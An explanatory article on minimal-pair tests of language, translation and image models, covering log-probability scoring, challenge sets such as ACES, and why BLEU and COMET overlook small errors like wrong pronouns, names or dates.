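# Minimal-pair tests of generative models: how comparing two near-identical outputs shows what BLEU and COMET miss

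## What a minimal-pair test is

A minimal-pair test checks whether a generative model has one particular ability, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or keeping a negation when it translates. Generative models produce text, translations, images, video or speech, and many can also score an output that somebody else has written. The tester gives the model two outputs, one right and one wrong, that differ in only one controlled respect, and checks which one the model rates as more probable. For a language model, the two outputs might be "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The tester repeats this with hundreds or thousands of pairs, and the share in which the model gives the right output the higher probability measures that ability. Researchers also call the method contrastive evaluation.

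Most published scores average over many abilities. Developers of translation systems report BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, or COMET, which uses a neural network to rate the translation. Developers of language models report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) cites a comparison of two models in which the one with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult subject-verb agreement as the other. Difficult agreement is rare in ordinary text, so these errors barely affected the average.

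### How a model gives a sentence a probability

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. In their running example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the text "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

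Scoring uses the same numbers but leaves out the drawing. The tester supplies a finished sentence, and at each position the program reads off the probability that the model gave to the token actually standing there, however unlikely it was. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these numbers:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

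The upright bar means "given". Such products shrink fast. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin score the four-word restaurant query "i want english food" with a very simple model and get 0.000031. The product for a page of text would be smaller than the smallest number a computer can store, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the sums still show which of two sentences is more probable. The sum is the log-probability of the sentence. It is negative because every probability is below one, and the more probable sentence has the score closer to zero.

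The table works through one pair with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability in "The cats sleep." | Logarithm | Probability in "The cats sleeps." | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| cats | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| sleep / sleeps | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| . | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0000004 | −14.73 | 0.00000001 | −18.42 |

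The correct sentence's log-probability is 3.69 higher, so the model rates it 40 times as probable as the incorrect one. "The" and "cats" contribute nothing to the gap, since both sentences begin with them. The verb accounts for a factor of ten. The full stop accounts for the remaining factor of four, because in the incorrect sentence the model predicts it from text that already contains a mistake. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, warn that a wrong word influences every later token in this way, with effects that are hard to foresee.

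A tester can avoid that by comparing only the two verbs, but this works only when everything that determines the correct word comes before it. Marvin and Linzen give the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" as a case where it fails. The sentences differ in their first word, but the second becomes ungrammatical only at "ever", so Marvin and Linzen compared complete sentences.

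For translation, the sum is calculated the same way, except that the model also conditions on the source sentence at every step. Testers usually divide the sum by the length of the translation, and this can change which of the two translations scores higher.

The tester never asks the model a question. If the tester typed "Is this sentence grammatical?" into a chatbot, the reply would also depend on whether the model had learned what "grammatical" means. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that never saw the word in training. It could handle sentence structure as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

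### The pair, the foil and the forced choice

The two outputs form a minimal pair. The wrong one is called the foil, and the tester usually makes it by changing the right one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a strict definition, in which the outputs differ in a single token. Other work requires a single difference but lets it be any size, since changing one verb may affect two tokens and omitting a clause from a translation may remove a dozen.

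The test is a forced choice, so the model can only rank the two members of the pair. It cannot offer a third version or show that it would never have written either.

Testers compare two sentences because the probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was very improbable, at least when he coined it. Using a probability threshold to decide which sentences are grammatical would also wrongly reject some of them. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some must fall below any threshold above zero.

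Hu and colleagues put the case for pairs into a formula. They treat each sentence as the expression of some message *m*, which the speaker has put into words either correctly (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is then a sum over all messages and both outcomes:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The last factor is how likely anyone is to want to express the message, and it can easily outweigh the others. If two sentences express the same message, that factor is the same for both, and the remaining difference comes mostly from errors being rarer than correct wording. They therefore define a minimal pair as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ by exactly one error and that a listener would almost certainly take to mean the same thing. They illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and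 "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical and five are not, which gives fifteen pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical string, but only seven of these are minimal pairs.

Even when two sentences differ by only one word, the difference in their message can affect their probabilities. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the faulty "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", which Hu and colleagues attribute to people writing about one moon far more often than about several. Their example of a badly controlled pair is "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model may well score the second higher just because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia", so the result would not show whether the model handles "herself" correctly.

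Some linguists object to minimal-pair tests, arguing that people can judge a sentence without seeing another version, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that, by their formula, the probabilities of good and bad sentences should overlap heavily even for a model with a sound grasp of grammar. This defends using probability as a measure, but it doesn't settle whether a model judges sentences in anything like the way a person does.

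People decide which sentence in a pair counts as right, and benchmark builders check that decision by giving other people the same forced choice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) defines a pair's support as the share of judges who pick the intended sentence, and treats a label as unsupported when that share is half or less.

### Contrastive accuracy and chance

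Contrastive accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct member gets the higher score. With N pairs, it is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ P(correct) > P(foil) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The margin plays no part. A pair that the correct sentence wins by a factor of 40 counts exactly as much as one that it wins by a hair.

A score is meaningful only when compared with chance level, the score that guessing would earn. With two options, chance level is 50%. Guessing on 50 pairs will usually score between about 36% and 64%, and on 1,000 pairs between about 47% and 53%. Chance level falls as options are added. Gallagher and Heyer tested Georgian, where a noun's ending depends on its role and the verb's tense. They offered each model three forms of the same noun, only one of them right, so chance level was one in three. An older multilingual model,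 mBERT, picked the right form of the subject in 8% of the sentences that called for the ergative, the ending that marks the subject of certain past-tense verbs. A score so far below chance suggests that the model systematically preferred a wrong form, probably because nominative nouns outnumber ergative ones by 24 to one in the Georgian collection behind the test. Under whole-sentence scoring, mBERT got 14% on the same sentences, while mGPT, a larger model that its developers had tuned on Georgian, got 84%.

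A system can also score above chance without any skill. In the study that brought the method to neural language models, 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia sentences were singular, so a system that always picked the singular verb would score 68%.

### From linguistics to language models and translation

Linguists used minimal pairs long before language models existed. In phonology, the study of speech sounds, "pin" and "bin" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that *p* and *b* are separate units of English. Linguists who study syntax compare pairs of sentences in a similar way. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) gives the example of "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" Native speakers with no training in grammar accept the first and reject the second. To check a colleague's judgment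 about such a pair, linguists often show people both sentences and have them choose one.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test of neural networks. LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, were then the dominant type of network for language. English agreement made a good probe because the noun nearest the verb is often not the one it agrees with. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" stands right before it. Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. They used about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb to set up four training tasks, three of which taught the network about agreement directly. The fourth network learned only to predict the next word. They tested it by comparing the probability it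 gave the original verb form with the probability it gave the same verb in the other number, such as "are" against "is".

The word-predicting network chose the wrong verb in 6.78% of sentences, against 0.83% for a network trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The word-predicting network did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. A far larger model from Google erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to teach a network agreement. But by 2019 GPT-2, which had learned from word prediction alone, chose the right verb in 89.0% of the agreement pairs in BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, compared with 90.9% for individual human judges.

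*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering the method for language models. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, also credits a 2015 paper he wrote with Barry Haddow. Sennrich applied the method to translation in work published in 2017. Translation systems before neural networks assembled sentences from stored phrases, and they often could not produce a given human translation and so could not score it. A neural system can score any translation of any source sentence. Sennrich therefore copied human translations from English into German and used rules to put one error into each copy. In one pair, deleting the two-letter prefix of *unsicher* ("uncertain") leaves *sicher* ("certain"), which reverses the meaning. The collection, LingEval97, holds about 97,000 pairs in five categories of error, and it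 distinguished between systems with similar BLEU scores.

The following year, Marvin and Linzen extended the method to more kinds of English grammar. They generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, covering reflexive pronouns and words like "ever" as well as agreement. They also specified that a model may give an ungrammatical sentence some probability, as long as it gives the matched grammatical sentence more.

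### What the result licenses

Passing a minimal pair shows that the model ranks one given output above another. When researchers write that a model "prefers" the correct sentence, they mean only that it gives that sentence a higher score.

The result does not show what the model would write on its own. In the invented example, "sleep" has a probability of 0.01 after "The cats" and "sleeps" has 0.001, which leaves 0.989 for everything else. A model with these numbers would usually continue with some other word, perhaps "are" or "were". Sennrich points out that a translation system may rate the reference above the foil and still make the foil's mistake in its own best translation, or rate the foil higher and then translate correctly. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, describe ranking and generating as two interfaces to the same model.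 Testers observe the ranking, while users see the generated text.

### Tests of models, tests of metrics, and contests between models

Researchers also use similar pairs to test metrics, which are programs that grade translations, such as BLEU and COMET. No translation model is involved. A collection of these pairs is called a challenge set. Each example in *ACES* (2022), a large challenge set, contains a source sentence, a human reference translation and two candidate translations, one of which has the error of interest. The metric passes if it grades the better candidate higher. Some of the pairs are deliberately less controlled than those used to test models, with flaws in both candidates and a worse flaw in one, because real translations seldom contain exactly one mistake. According to *ACES* (2023), the Conference on Machine Translation, whose yearly competitions compare translation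 systems and metrics, introduced building challenge sets as a task in 2021.

A minimal-pair test, whether of a model or of a metric, fixes in advance both the difference between two texts and which one is right. This distinguishes it from a contest between two models, in which both answer the same request and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer. The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of human visitors, and *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) has a language model compare translations between Japanese and English two at a time. The two texts in such a contest may differ in every word, and both may be good or both bad. Because nobody has controlled the difference between them, a vote shows which answer the judge preferred but not why.

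## Why BLEU and COMET can miss small differences

BLEU and COMET are aggregate metrics that each give a whole test set a single score. The effect of one wrong pronoun or date on that score depends on how the metric works.

### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so "the the the" scores poorly. For a test set, BLEU divides the total number of matches across all sentences by the total number of n-grams in the translations.

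It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root. If one precision is zero, so is the mean. Precision alone would favour very short translations made up of safe words, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty, BP. If the translations contain c words and the references r words, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Translations 10% shorter than the references lose about a tenth of their score. On the usual scale from 0 to 100,

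BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

*ACES*, a challenge set for metrics, includes an example in which BLEU scores a wrong translation far above a correct one. The reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." One candidate copies it but replaces "Madonna" with "Garza". Counting punctuation marks as words, 14 of its 15 words match, as do 12 of 14 pairs, 10 of 13 triples and 8 of 12 four-word sequences, so its BLEU is 80. The other candidate is correct but worded differently: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." It shares 8 of its 14 words with the reference, 2 of its 13 pairs and no longer sequences, so its BLEU is zero. Programs that score single sentences usually replace the zero counts with small values, which raises the score to about 9.

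### How COMET works

COMET uses a multilingual language model, called an encoder, to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, explain that COMET encodes the source sentence, the translation and the reference separately. It then condenses each text's token vectors into a single sentence vector. This step, called pooling, can be as simple as averaging. COMET combines the three sentence vectors position by position, for example by multiplying them and by taking the absolute differences. A few more network layers turn the result into a score.

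Those layers learn from human ratings, as Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. Most of the ratings come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where people rated system outputs from 0 to 100. Training is a regression that adjusts the network until its scores come close to the ratings. The finished metric gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the score for a test set is the average of its sentence scores.

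COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that scores a translation from the source alone, without a reference, which is called quality estimation. It encodes the source and translation together, so the vector of a translated word can depend directly on the source words. COMET and COMETKiwi take only text as input, so assessing tone of voice requires metrics that process speech.

### Rare errors vanish in the total

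In a hypothetical test set of 2,000 sentences with 20 words each, 60 sentences contain an ambiguous pronoun, such as an English "it" that could become any of three words in German. One system translates 30 of these pronouns correctly (50%), and an improved system translates 48 correctly (80%). The improvement is large, but it changes only 18 of the test set's 40,000 words.

A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. Eighteen one-word corrections therefore add at most 18, 36, 54 and 72 matches, respectively. The table is based on a brevity penalty of 1 and starting precisions that give a BLEU of about 42.

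| Length of n-gram | Number in the test set | Matches before | Matches after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 28,018 | 70.00% | 70.05% |
| 2 | 38,000 | 18,620 | 18,656 | 49.00% | 49.09% |
| 3 | 36,000 | 12,600 | 12,654 | 35.00% | 35.15% |
| 4 | 34,000 | 8,840 | 8,912 | 26.00% | 26.21% |

BLEU rises by 0.16 points, from 42.03 to 42.19. The real gain would be smaller, because a corrected pronoun completes a longer n-gram only if the neighbouring words also match the reference.

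In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a gap between two systems' scores must be to be meaningful. Across 14 pooled language pairs, a BLEU gap of 0.87 points gave 80% confidence that the gap was statistically significant, meaning that it was unlikely to come from the choice of test sentences. A gap of 3.0 points gave the same confidence that human ratings of the two systems would differ significantly. The pronoun gain is less than a fifth of the lower threshold.

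COMET also dilutes the gain, because it averages over sentences and only 18 of the 2,000 have changed. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) found that COMETKiwi scored the right pronoun in Greek translations an average of 0.0132 higher than a wrong one. Spread over the invented test set, that difference comes to about 0.0001. For the same version of COMETKiwi, Lavie and colleagues put the threshold for statistical significance at 0.0046, nearly 40 times as much, though the comparison is rough because their texts were often whole paragraphs. Changing the software version can affect the score more than correcting the pronouns. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English-Chinese translations with the same COMET model and got 0.911 from an outdated release of the program and 0.862 from a newer one.

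Scoring only the 60 sentences that contain such a pronoun removes the dilution and raises the largest possible BLEU gain to about five points. This helps only if the metric scores the correct version of each sentence higher, and often it doesn't.

### One changed word hardly moves a sentence vector

If a sentence vector is the average of 20 token vectors, replacing one token directly moves the average by only a twentieth of the change in that token's vector. The other token vectors also shift a little because they depend on context, but two sentences that differ in one word still tend to have similar vectors.

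Kalogeros and colleagues tested this in August 2026. Two translation experts took 1,212 English sentences with professional Greek translations and wrote faulty copies of the Greek, each with one intended error, which gave 1,850 pairs in 15 categories. The team ran the pairs through five general-purpose sentence-embedding models, which give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even across languages. A model passed a pair if the English sentence's vector was more similar to that of the correct Greek sentence than to that of the faulty one.

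The five models passed between 81% and 89% of the pairs, but they did far worse when the error was purely grammatical. Their contrastive accuracy ranged from 40% to 61% on pronouns and from 47% to 71% on verb tense and aspect. Guessing would score 50%. In BGE-M3, the best of the five, a wrong name lowered the similarity by 0.0696 on average, and a wrong pronoun by 0.0013.

Unlike these embedding models, COMETKiwi was trained to judge translations. It passed 94.5% of the same pairs, including 89% of the pronoun pairs and 83% of the tense pairs. Training on human ratings evidently makes a metric more sensitive to small grammatical changes. But COMETKiwi passed only 72% of the date and time pairs, while every embedding model passed at least 93%. It also passed fewer of the number pairs, 89% against at least 97% for all five embedding models. There were only 75 date pairs, so the 72% could be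 off by about ten points, but the gap is at least 21 points. Pooling can't fully explain these failures, because the embedding models also pool and did much better on dates. Perhaps the ratings in COMETKiwi's training data penalised few wrong dates.

Rei and colleagues suspect that COMET misses some small differences because it encodes each text separately. They made 2,610 Chinese-to-English translations, each containing a serious error, and used several methods to estimate which words mattered most to a metric's score. For COMET, these methods often failed to identify the incorrect word when the error was in a negation, a name or a number. The methods did better for UniTE, which encodes all the texts together and can therefore match words across them. Rei and colleagues hypothesize that COMET may represent different numbers too similarly. They tested only the estimates of word importance,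 not whether COMET scored the faulty translations lower.

An attempt to improve COMET supports the idea that it lacks word-by-word information. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) aligned each translation with its reference, marked every token as matching or not, and trained COMET with these marks as an extra input. They tested it on DEMETR, a challenge set of 31,000 examples, each pairing a machine translation into English with a copy that has one added mistake. Accuracy rose from 93.7% to 96.2%. The added information is the kind BLEU uses, although BLEU alone scored only 78.5%.

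### References that do not show the difference

A reference-based metric can only distinguish outputs as finely as its reference allows. *ACES* tests this directly, with 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. It scores a metric by subtracting the number of pairs the metric gets wrong from the number it gets right and dividing by the total, counting ties as wrong. The figures that follow give contrastive accuracy, which is this score plus one, divided by two.

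In one group of examples, the reference fits both candidates. A German source sentence mentions a manager who fired *die Bäckerin*, a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", while the candidates have "the female baker" and "the male baker". Only the source shows which is right. BLEU doesn't use the source, so it cannot do better than chance here. COMET does, yet the 2022 version, COMET-22, averaged only 67% on this and similar tests. COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, averaged 84%.

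COMET-22 chose the correct translation at least 97% of the time when the source described a woman, but only 19% of the time when it described a man in a job that people associate with women. For those jobs, it mostly favoured the female version regardless of the source. Rei and colleagues found other signs that COMET relies more on the reference than on the source: the method that best explained its scores compared the translation with the reference and did not use the source.

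The opposite problem arises when the faulty candidate looks more like the reference than the correct one does, as with Madonna and Garza. That pair is the hardest of three levels that *ACES* uses for numbers and names:

- At the easiest level, both candidates are the same paraphrase of the reference, and one has a wrong name or number.
- At the middle level, the faulty candidate is a copy of the reference with the error added, and the correct one is a paraphrase that stays close to the reference.
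- At the hardest level, the faulty candidate is again an altered copy, but the correct one is a paraphrase with very different wording.

Accuracy fell with each level, and much more steeply for metrics that use a reference. Most neural metrics had handled changed numbers well in a 2021 WMT test, but that test used only the easiest kind of pair. Whether a metric can detect wrong numbers therefore depends on what the correct candidate looks like.

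Other tests in *ACES* show the same pattern. When two place names were swapped in an otherwise familiar sentence, reference-based metrics averaged 52.5% accuracy, close to guessing, and reference-free metrics averaged 61.5%. *ACES* also corrected real translation errors in two ways, with the exact word from the reference or with a synonym. When the correction used a synonym instead of the reference word, the accuracy of reference-based metrics fell by 11, 16 and 22 percentage points in the three kinds of error tested, while that of reference-free metrics rose slightly.

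Poor references also make metrics less reliable outside challenge sets. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, human raters placed the reference translations well down the ranking for English-Russian, English-Chinese and Czech-German. Lavie and colleagues compared these language pairs with those where the reference ranked first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking of systems, BLEU scored 0.151 lower with the poor references and COMET-22 scored 0.043 lower.

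### One number for several abilities

Even a metric that scored every sentence correctly would combine different abilities in one number. A new version of a system might choose better pronouns but write clumsier sentences, and get the same score.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, measured how often adequacy and fluency conflict. Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and fluency is how natural and grammatical it is. The researchers used translations from WMT 2023 and 2024 in which experts had marked and classified every error. When they compared systems two at a time, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency in 26% to 33% of the comparisons. When the rankings conflict like this, a single score can agree with only one of them, and current metrics mostly agree with the adequacy ranking.

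BLEU and COMET can miss small differences partly because developers favour metrics that agree with human rankings of the systems at WMT. These systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12, so metrics that measure adequacy well look better in this test than metrics that measure fluency well.

### What challenge sets found

The table gives contrastive accuracy on *ACES* for the main kinds of error, averaged over the phenomena in each.

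| Error in the faulty translation | BLEU | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 87% | 67% | 68% |
| Omitted content | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Mistranslation | 35% | 77% | 80% |
| Text left untranslated | 68% | 77% | 62% |
| Too specific ("BMW" for "car") | 8% | 85% | 87% |
| Too general ("vehicle" for "car") | 7% | 77% | 79% |
| Wrong language | 83% | 34% | 32% |

BLEU's scores of 7% and 8% have the same cause as its failure with Madonna. For these two categories, *ACES* made the faulty translation by changing one noun in the reference and used a paraphrase as the correct one. BLEU is good at catching added words because they match nothing in the reference and so lower its precision, while COMET often scores the longer text higher. For the wrong-language category, the faulty candidate was a good human translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish.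 COMETKiwi isn't given the language the user wanted, so its 32% is hardly a fair measure of how well it evaluates translations. COMET-22 did little better, even though it has a reference in the right language.

Amrhein and colleagues, who built *ACES*, also combine the results in a single weighted score that can range from −29.1 to 29.1, though they caution against ranking metrics by it alone. In the 2023 results, BLEU scored −2.9, COMET-22 13.5 and COMETKiwi 18.0, but BLEU still beat both COMET metrics on the tests for additions and for translations in the wrong language.

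Zouhar and colleagues found similar gaps in COMET with cruder errors. They replaced all of one system's English-German translations with empty lines. The average COMET-22 score was 0.335 for the empty lines and 0.837 for the real translations. When they scored the system's Ukrainian output as if it were Russian, the score dropped only from 0.853 to 0.797. They recommend checking for such outputs with BLEU or chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, and setting their scores to zero.

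BLEU and COMET can also be unreliable at identifying very bad translations. At WMT 2025, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics identified translations that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations that a metric flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For Serbian, F1 was 86% for a second human rater, 55% for COMETKiwi, 42% for COMET-22 and 18% for BLEU.

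WMT 2025 also ran the competing metrics on challenge sets from outside researchers. Lavie and colleagues report that the metrics still rated fluent but irrelevant text too highly, showed systematic gender bias, gave unstable scores to very poor translations and agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data. Some developers had already tried to fix the first weakness through training. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google metric that scores translations with or without a reference. Its training data include artificial bad translations, including fluent but unrelated ones and ones that leave out or add content. Juraska and colleagues also note that most of the 2025 challenge sets came without references. BLEU needs references, so those sets cannot test it.

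The 2026 round has the same form. Researchers had until July 16 to send WMT challenge sets. Metric developers then score the sets, and the researchers analyse the results. For the main scoring task, WMT (2026) announced references for only some language pairs. These references are all machine translations that people corrected or an automatic process selected. They may share wording with the output of the systems under test, which could distort any metric that counts overlap.

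### Ranking whole systems

Aggregate metrics do much better at their intended job of telling good translation systems from bad ones. Lavie and colleagues scored each metric by how well it agreed with human raters on every pair of systems, taking into account how clear the difference between the systems was. A metric given only the source text, without the translations, scored 0.509. BLEU scored 0.770, chrF 0.789 and COMET-22 0.709. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that the organisers prompted to grade translations, scored highest, at 0.849.

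BLEU rarely beats COMET. On data from WMT 2022, Glushkova and colleagues found that COMET's scores for single texts had a correlation of 0.321 with expert ratings, compared with 0.150 for BLEU's. BLEU beat COMET on the 2025 systems partly because some of them had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics, and COMET is a popular target. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769.

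A metric can rank systems well without scoring individual sentences well. A better system usually makes fewer errors of many kinds, so a metric that detects only some of them can still rank it correctly. Used as a metric, GPT-4.1 came first at ranking whole systems in 2025, but it agreed with people on single texts less often than BLEU did (0.489 against 0.543).

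## How the pairs are built, and how a badly built foil gives the answer away

Minimal pairs isolate errors that BLEU and COMET can miss, but only if the two members differ in nothing but the error. There are several ways to make foils, and each allows different kinds of unwanted variation.

### Ways of making a foil

Grammar templates give the tightest control. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses sentence patterns for 67 contrasts in English grammar. A program filled each pattern 1,000 times from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, labelled for properties such as whether a verb takes an object. One pair is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one, so neither length nor a rare word elsewhere in the sentence can decide the result. Some sentences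 are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but then both sentences in the pair are equally odd.

Sentences made from templates are monotonous, however. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 40,100 grammatical sentences in an earlier Russian set made this way contain only 126 different tokens. Templates can also put the clue to an error right beside it. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61% on BLiMP as a whole but 80% on irregular verb forms, where the pairs look like "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle".

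Rule-based edits start from sentences people wrote, which gives more variety. In Sennrich's LingEval97, the correct German for "he is resting" is *er ruht sich aus*. The foil replaces the particle *aus* with *an*, which never occurs with that verb in the training data. To test names, the rules swap two neighbouring letters, turning *Ensigns* into *Enisgns*.

Some edits fail to produce a mistake. The German pronoun *sie* means both "she" and "they", so changing the number of its verb can give another correct sentence, and only the English source shows which one is right. Sennrich counted these 2,520 pairs separately, and three systems that he trained got about 87% of them right, compared with 91% to 93% of all subject-verb pairs. For each category, he also tried to solve 20 pairs that his best system had failed, and estimated from them that a person could get between 98.5% and 99.9% right.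 The pairs he couldn't solve had errors in the human translation or no clear answer, such as the gender of "the 20-year-old".

Published sentences bring another problem, because the correct sentence may have been in a model's training data and score higher for that reason alone. Taktasheva and colleagues made 45,000 pairs by editing Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. They averaged the log-probabilities of each original sentence's least probable tokens under each of 25 language models. A sentence with no improbable tokens was probably in the training data, so they dropped every pair whose original had a high average under any of the models.

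Hand-written pairs can cover contrasts that no rule captures. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,761 pairs from the advice on good French published by Quebec's language office. In one entry, *tout comme* ("just like") replaces *incluant* ("including") in *La loi fédérale, incluant les lois provinciales* ("the federal law, including the provincial laws"), because federal law does not include provincial law. Writing pairs by hand is slow, and it doesn't guarantee that the two sentences differ in only one way. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) showed native speakers 528 hand-made Romanian items and later left out 13 with flaws, such as a second agreement error in one of the sentences.

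Language models write foils quickly and fluently. Popa and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples for each of 50 contrasts and had it generate 6,000 more pairs. The four pretrained models in their study scored between 82% and 92% on the hand-written pairs and between 90% and 95% on the generated ones. But most of the small models they trained from scratch did slightly worse on the generated pairs.

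*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds foils for image captions by instructing ChatGPT to pick a word in a correct caption and replace it, keeping the sentence grammatical and sensible. An older rule-based method had changed "Two adult bears play fight in the water" so that the bears were in soda. ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks. This makes the foil plausible, but it gives up control over how many words change and how long the foil is. The foil may also still be true. If the caption mentions a child and ChatGPT writes "girl", the new caption may describe the photograph just as well.

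Changing only one thing is hardest in images, because image models often alter more than the instruction asks for. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) generated 80 scenes and had an image model redraw each about 22 times with one change, such as turning a red metal tin blue. The edits changed 8% of the pixels on average, compared with about 97% in older sets that pair two separate pictures, though edits to a pose or an action changed 21% to 31%. One author inspected all 2,287 attempts and discarded 511 (22%) because an object had appeared, vanished or moved, or because the caption did not match the edit or did not make clear which object had changed. A further check of 300 pairs found unintended changes in 0.67%.

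A simulated scene gives the builder complete control over what is where. One such set, CIVET, places cut-out pictures of real objects on a simple grid. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, object that these scenes look too unlike the photographs that models learn from. They instead have an image generator draw realistic scenes from captions and other models reject the faulty ones. Few images pass when the scene is complicated. Out of 100,000 captions that place three coloured objects on a white background, only 3,074 led to an acceptable image. Scenes with magenta or olive objects failed more often, so those colours are rare in the finished test.

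### Checking the pairs with people

A foil has to be wrong, and neither a rule nor a language model can guarantee that. Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) first checked the foils in *VALSE*, a set of photographs with correct and foiled captions, using a program that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. If the caption is "A mother scolds her son", then "A mother talks to her son" follows from it, so it is also true of the photograph and cannot be a foil. "A mother encourages her son" contradicts the caption, so it can be one. The program worked almost perfectly on spatial prepositions, but on actions, up to 97% of the foils it would have rejected were usable, so people judged those instead.

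Three people then judged every item in VALSE without knowing which text was the original caption. They could answer that the first text described the image, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. An item stayed if at least two of the three accepted the caption and rejected the foil, and 87.7% of the items met that standard.

Letting judges answer "both" matters because in a forced choice, someone who finds both sentences acceptable still has to pick one, and a majority will usually emerge. Beauchemin and colleagues used a forced choice with twelve native speakers of Quebec French. For sentences that leave a preposition without its noun, an average of 70% of the votes matched the majority. Twelve people guessing at random would reach about 61%, so many of these speakers may have had no real preference. The researchers still kept the pairs and treated the majority's choice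 as correct. Popa and colleagues were stricter with the pairs that Claude generated. They let judges mark both sentences as correct and kept a pair only if all its judges agreed, which left 5,942 of the 6,000.

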